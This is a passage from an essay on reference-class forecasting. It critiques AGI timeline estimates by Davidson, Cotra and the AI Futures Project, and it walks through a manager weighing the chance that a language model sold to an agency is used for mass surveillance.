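The more serious problem is that Davidson's framework counts a year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved that year. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. Other forecasters looked at the improvement and expected AGI much sooner. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance at 50 percent by 2034. His definition is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge work jobs, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

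This shows how far other evidence can move an outside view. It doesn't refute Davidson, who offered his figure as a starting point for people to adjust in light of such evidence. New evidence could also outweigh the manager's reference classes. If she learned that an agency was already testing the model on Americans' location data, she should stop relying on base rates from older contracts.

How much an error of this size matters depends on the decision. In December 2025 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had let overly long timelines control its funding. One commenter replied that the organization had put considerable effort into preparing for AGI within two decades because AGI that soon would be so important. On that reasoning, even a modest probability justified acting. This is a fair defense of starting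 to prepare, but how urgently to prepare depends on whether the probability is closer to 8 percent or 50 percent.

### Errors that every class shares

Leaving out one class at a time can't reveal an error that affects all of them. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague, made a well-known forecast of when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would need. She took a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, including the human brain and all of animal evolution, and her forecast centered on the 2050s.

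*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, finds that the comparisons hardly mattered, though they attracted much of the criticism. The highest and lowest comparisons roughly canceled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The serious mistake was in a number Cotra used with every comparison, the yearly rate at which better algorithms increase what a given amount of computation can do. She assumed about 30 percent, and the actual figure was about 200 percent.

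In 2023 Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model, with a median date of 2043 for AGI. When John Crox reran it with newer growth figures, the median moved to 2030.

The manager's three classes also share the assumption that outsiders eventually discovered every surveillance program. If some programs are still secret, all three of her rates may be too low, and leaving out a class would not reveal the problem.

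Agreement between methods can mislead for the same reason. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted when AI will be able to replace a leading AI company's programmers. It used three methods, which extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The results were very similar, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, took this as some reason for more confidence. But all three methods feed into the same model of how computing power and algorithms improve, so an error in that model could shift all three results together. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views.

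### Weights, overlaps and moral verdicts

The manager has to use judgment to choose the weights. She can base them on how well each class fits the link she thinks explains the outcome, but another careful person might choose differently. She should at least write the weights down before she works out the rates, so that she can't favor the class that gives the answer she wants.

Classes can also overlap. Suppose one company appears in both A and B because it gave an agency secret access and also sold it software. If the manager then learns that the program wasn't bulk surveillance, she has to correct both counts, and her estimate falls by about a quarter, from 0.43 to 0.32, because of one mistake about one company. She could avoid this by assigning each case to a single class or by showing the result with the shared case removed.

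A new technology may not belong in any of the classes. Earlier surveillance tools could not answer questions in plain English, so their record may be a poor guide to what agencies will do with a language model. She could reserve 20 percent of the weight for the possibility that none of her classes applies. If none does, the chance of surveillance could be anything from 0 to 1, so her estimate becomes a range from 0.34 to 0.54. Davidson similarly gave 10 percent of his initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

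Moral verdicts can't go into the average, because blame depends on the facts of the new case, not on how often earlier suppliers were guilty. A court condemned Tesch and most people honor Detroit's arms makers, but averaging those verdicts wouldn't show how guilty a new supplier is. A forecast can inform that judgment, because selling a tool with a 43 percent chance of misuse is more reckless than selling one with a 1 percent chance. But if the manager believes it is wrong to take any serious risk of helping with mass surveillance, they need to decide whether 19 percent is a serious risk.
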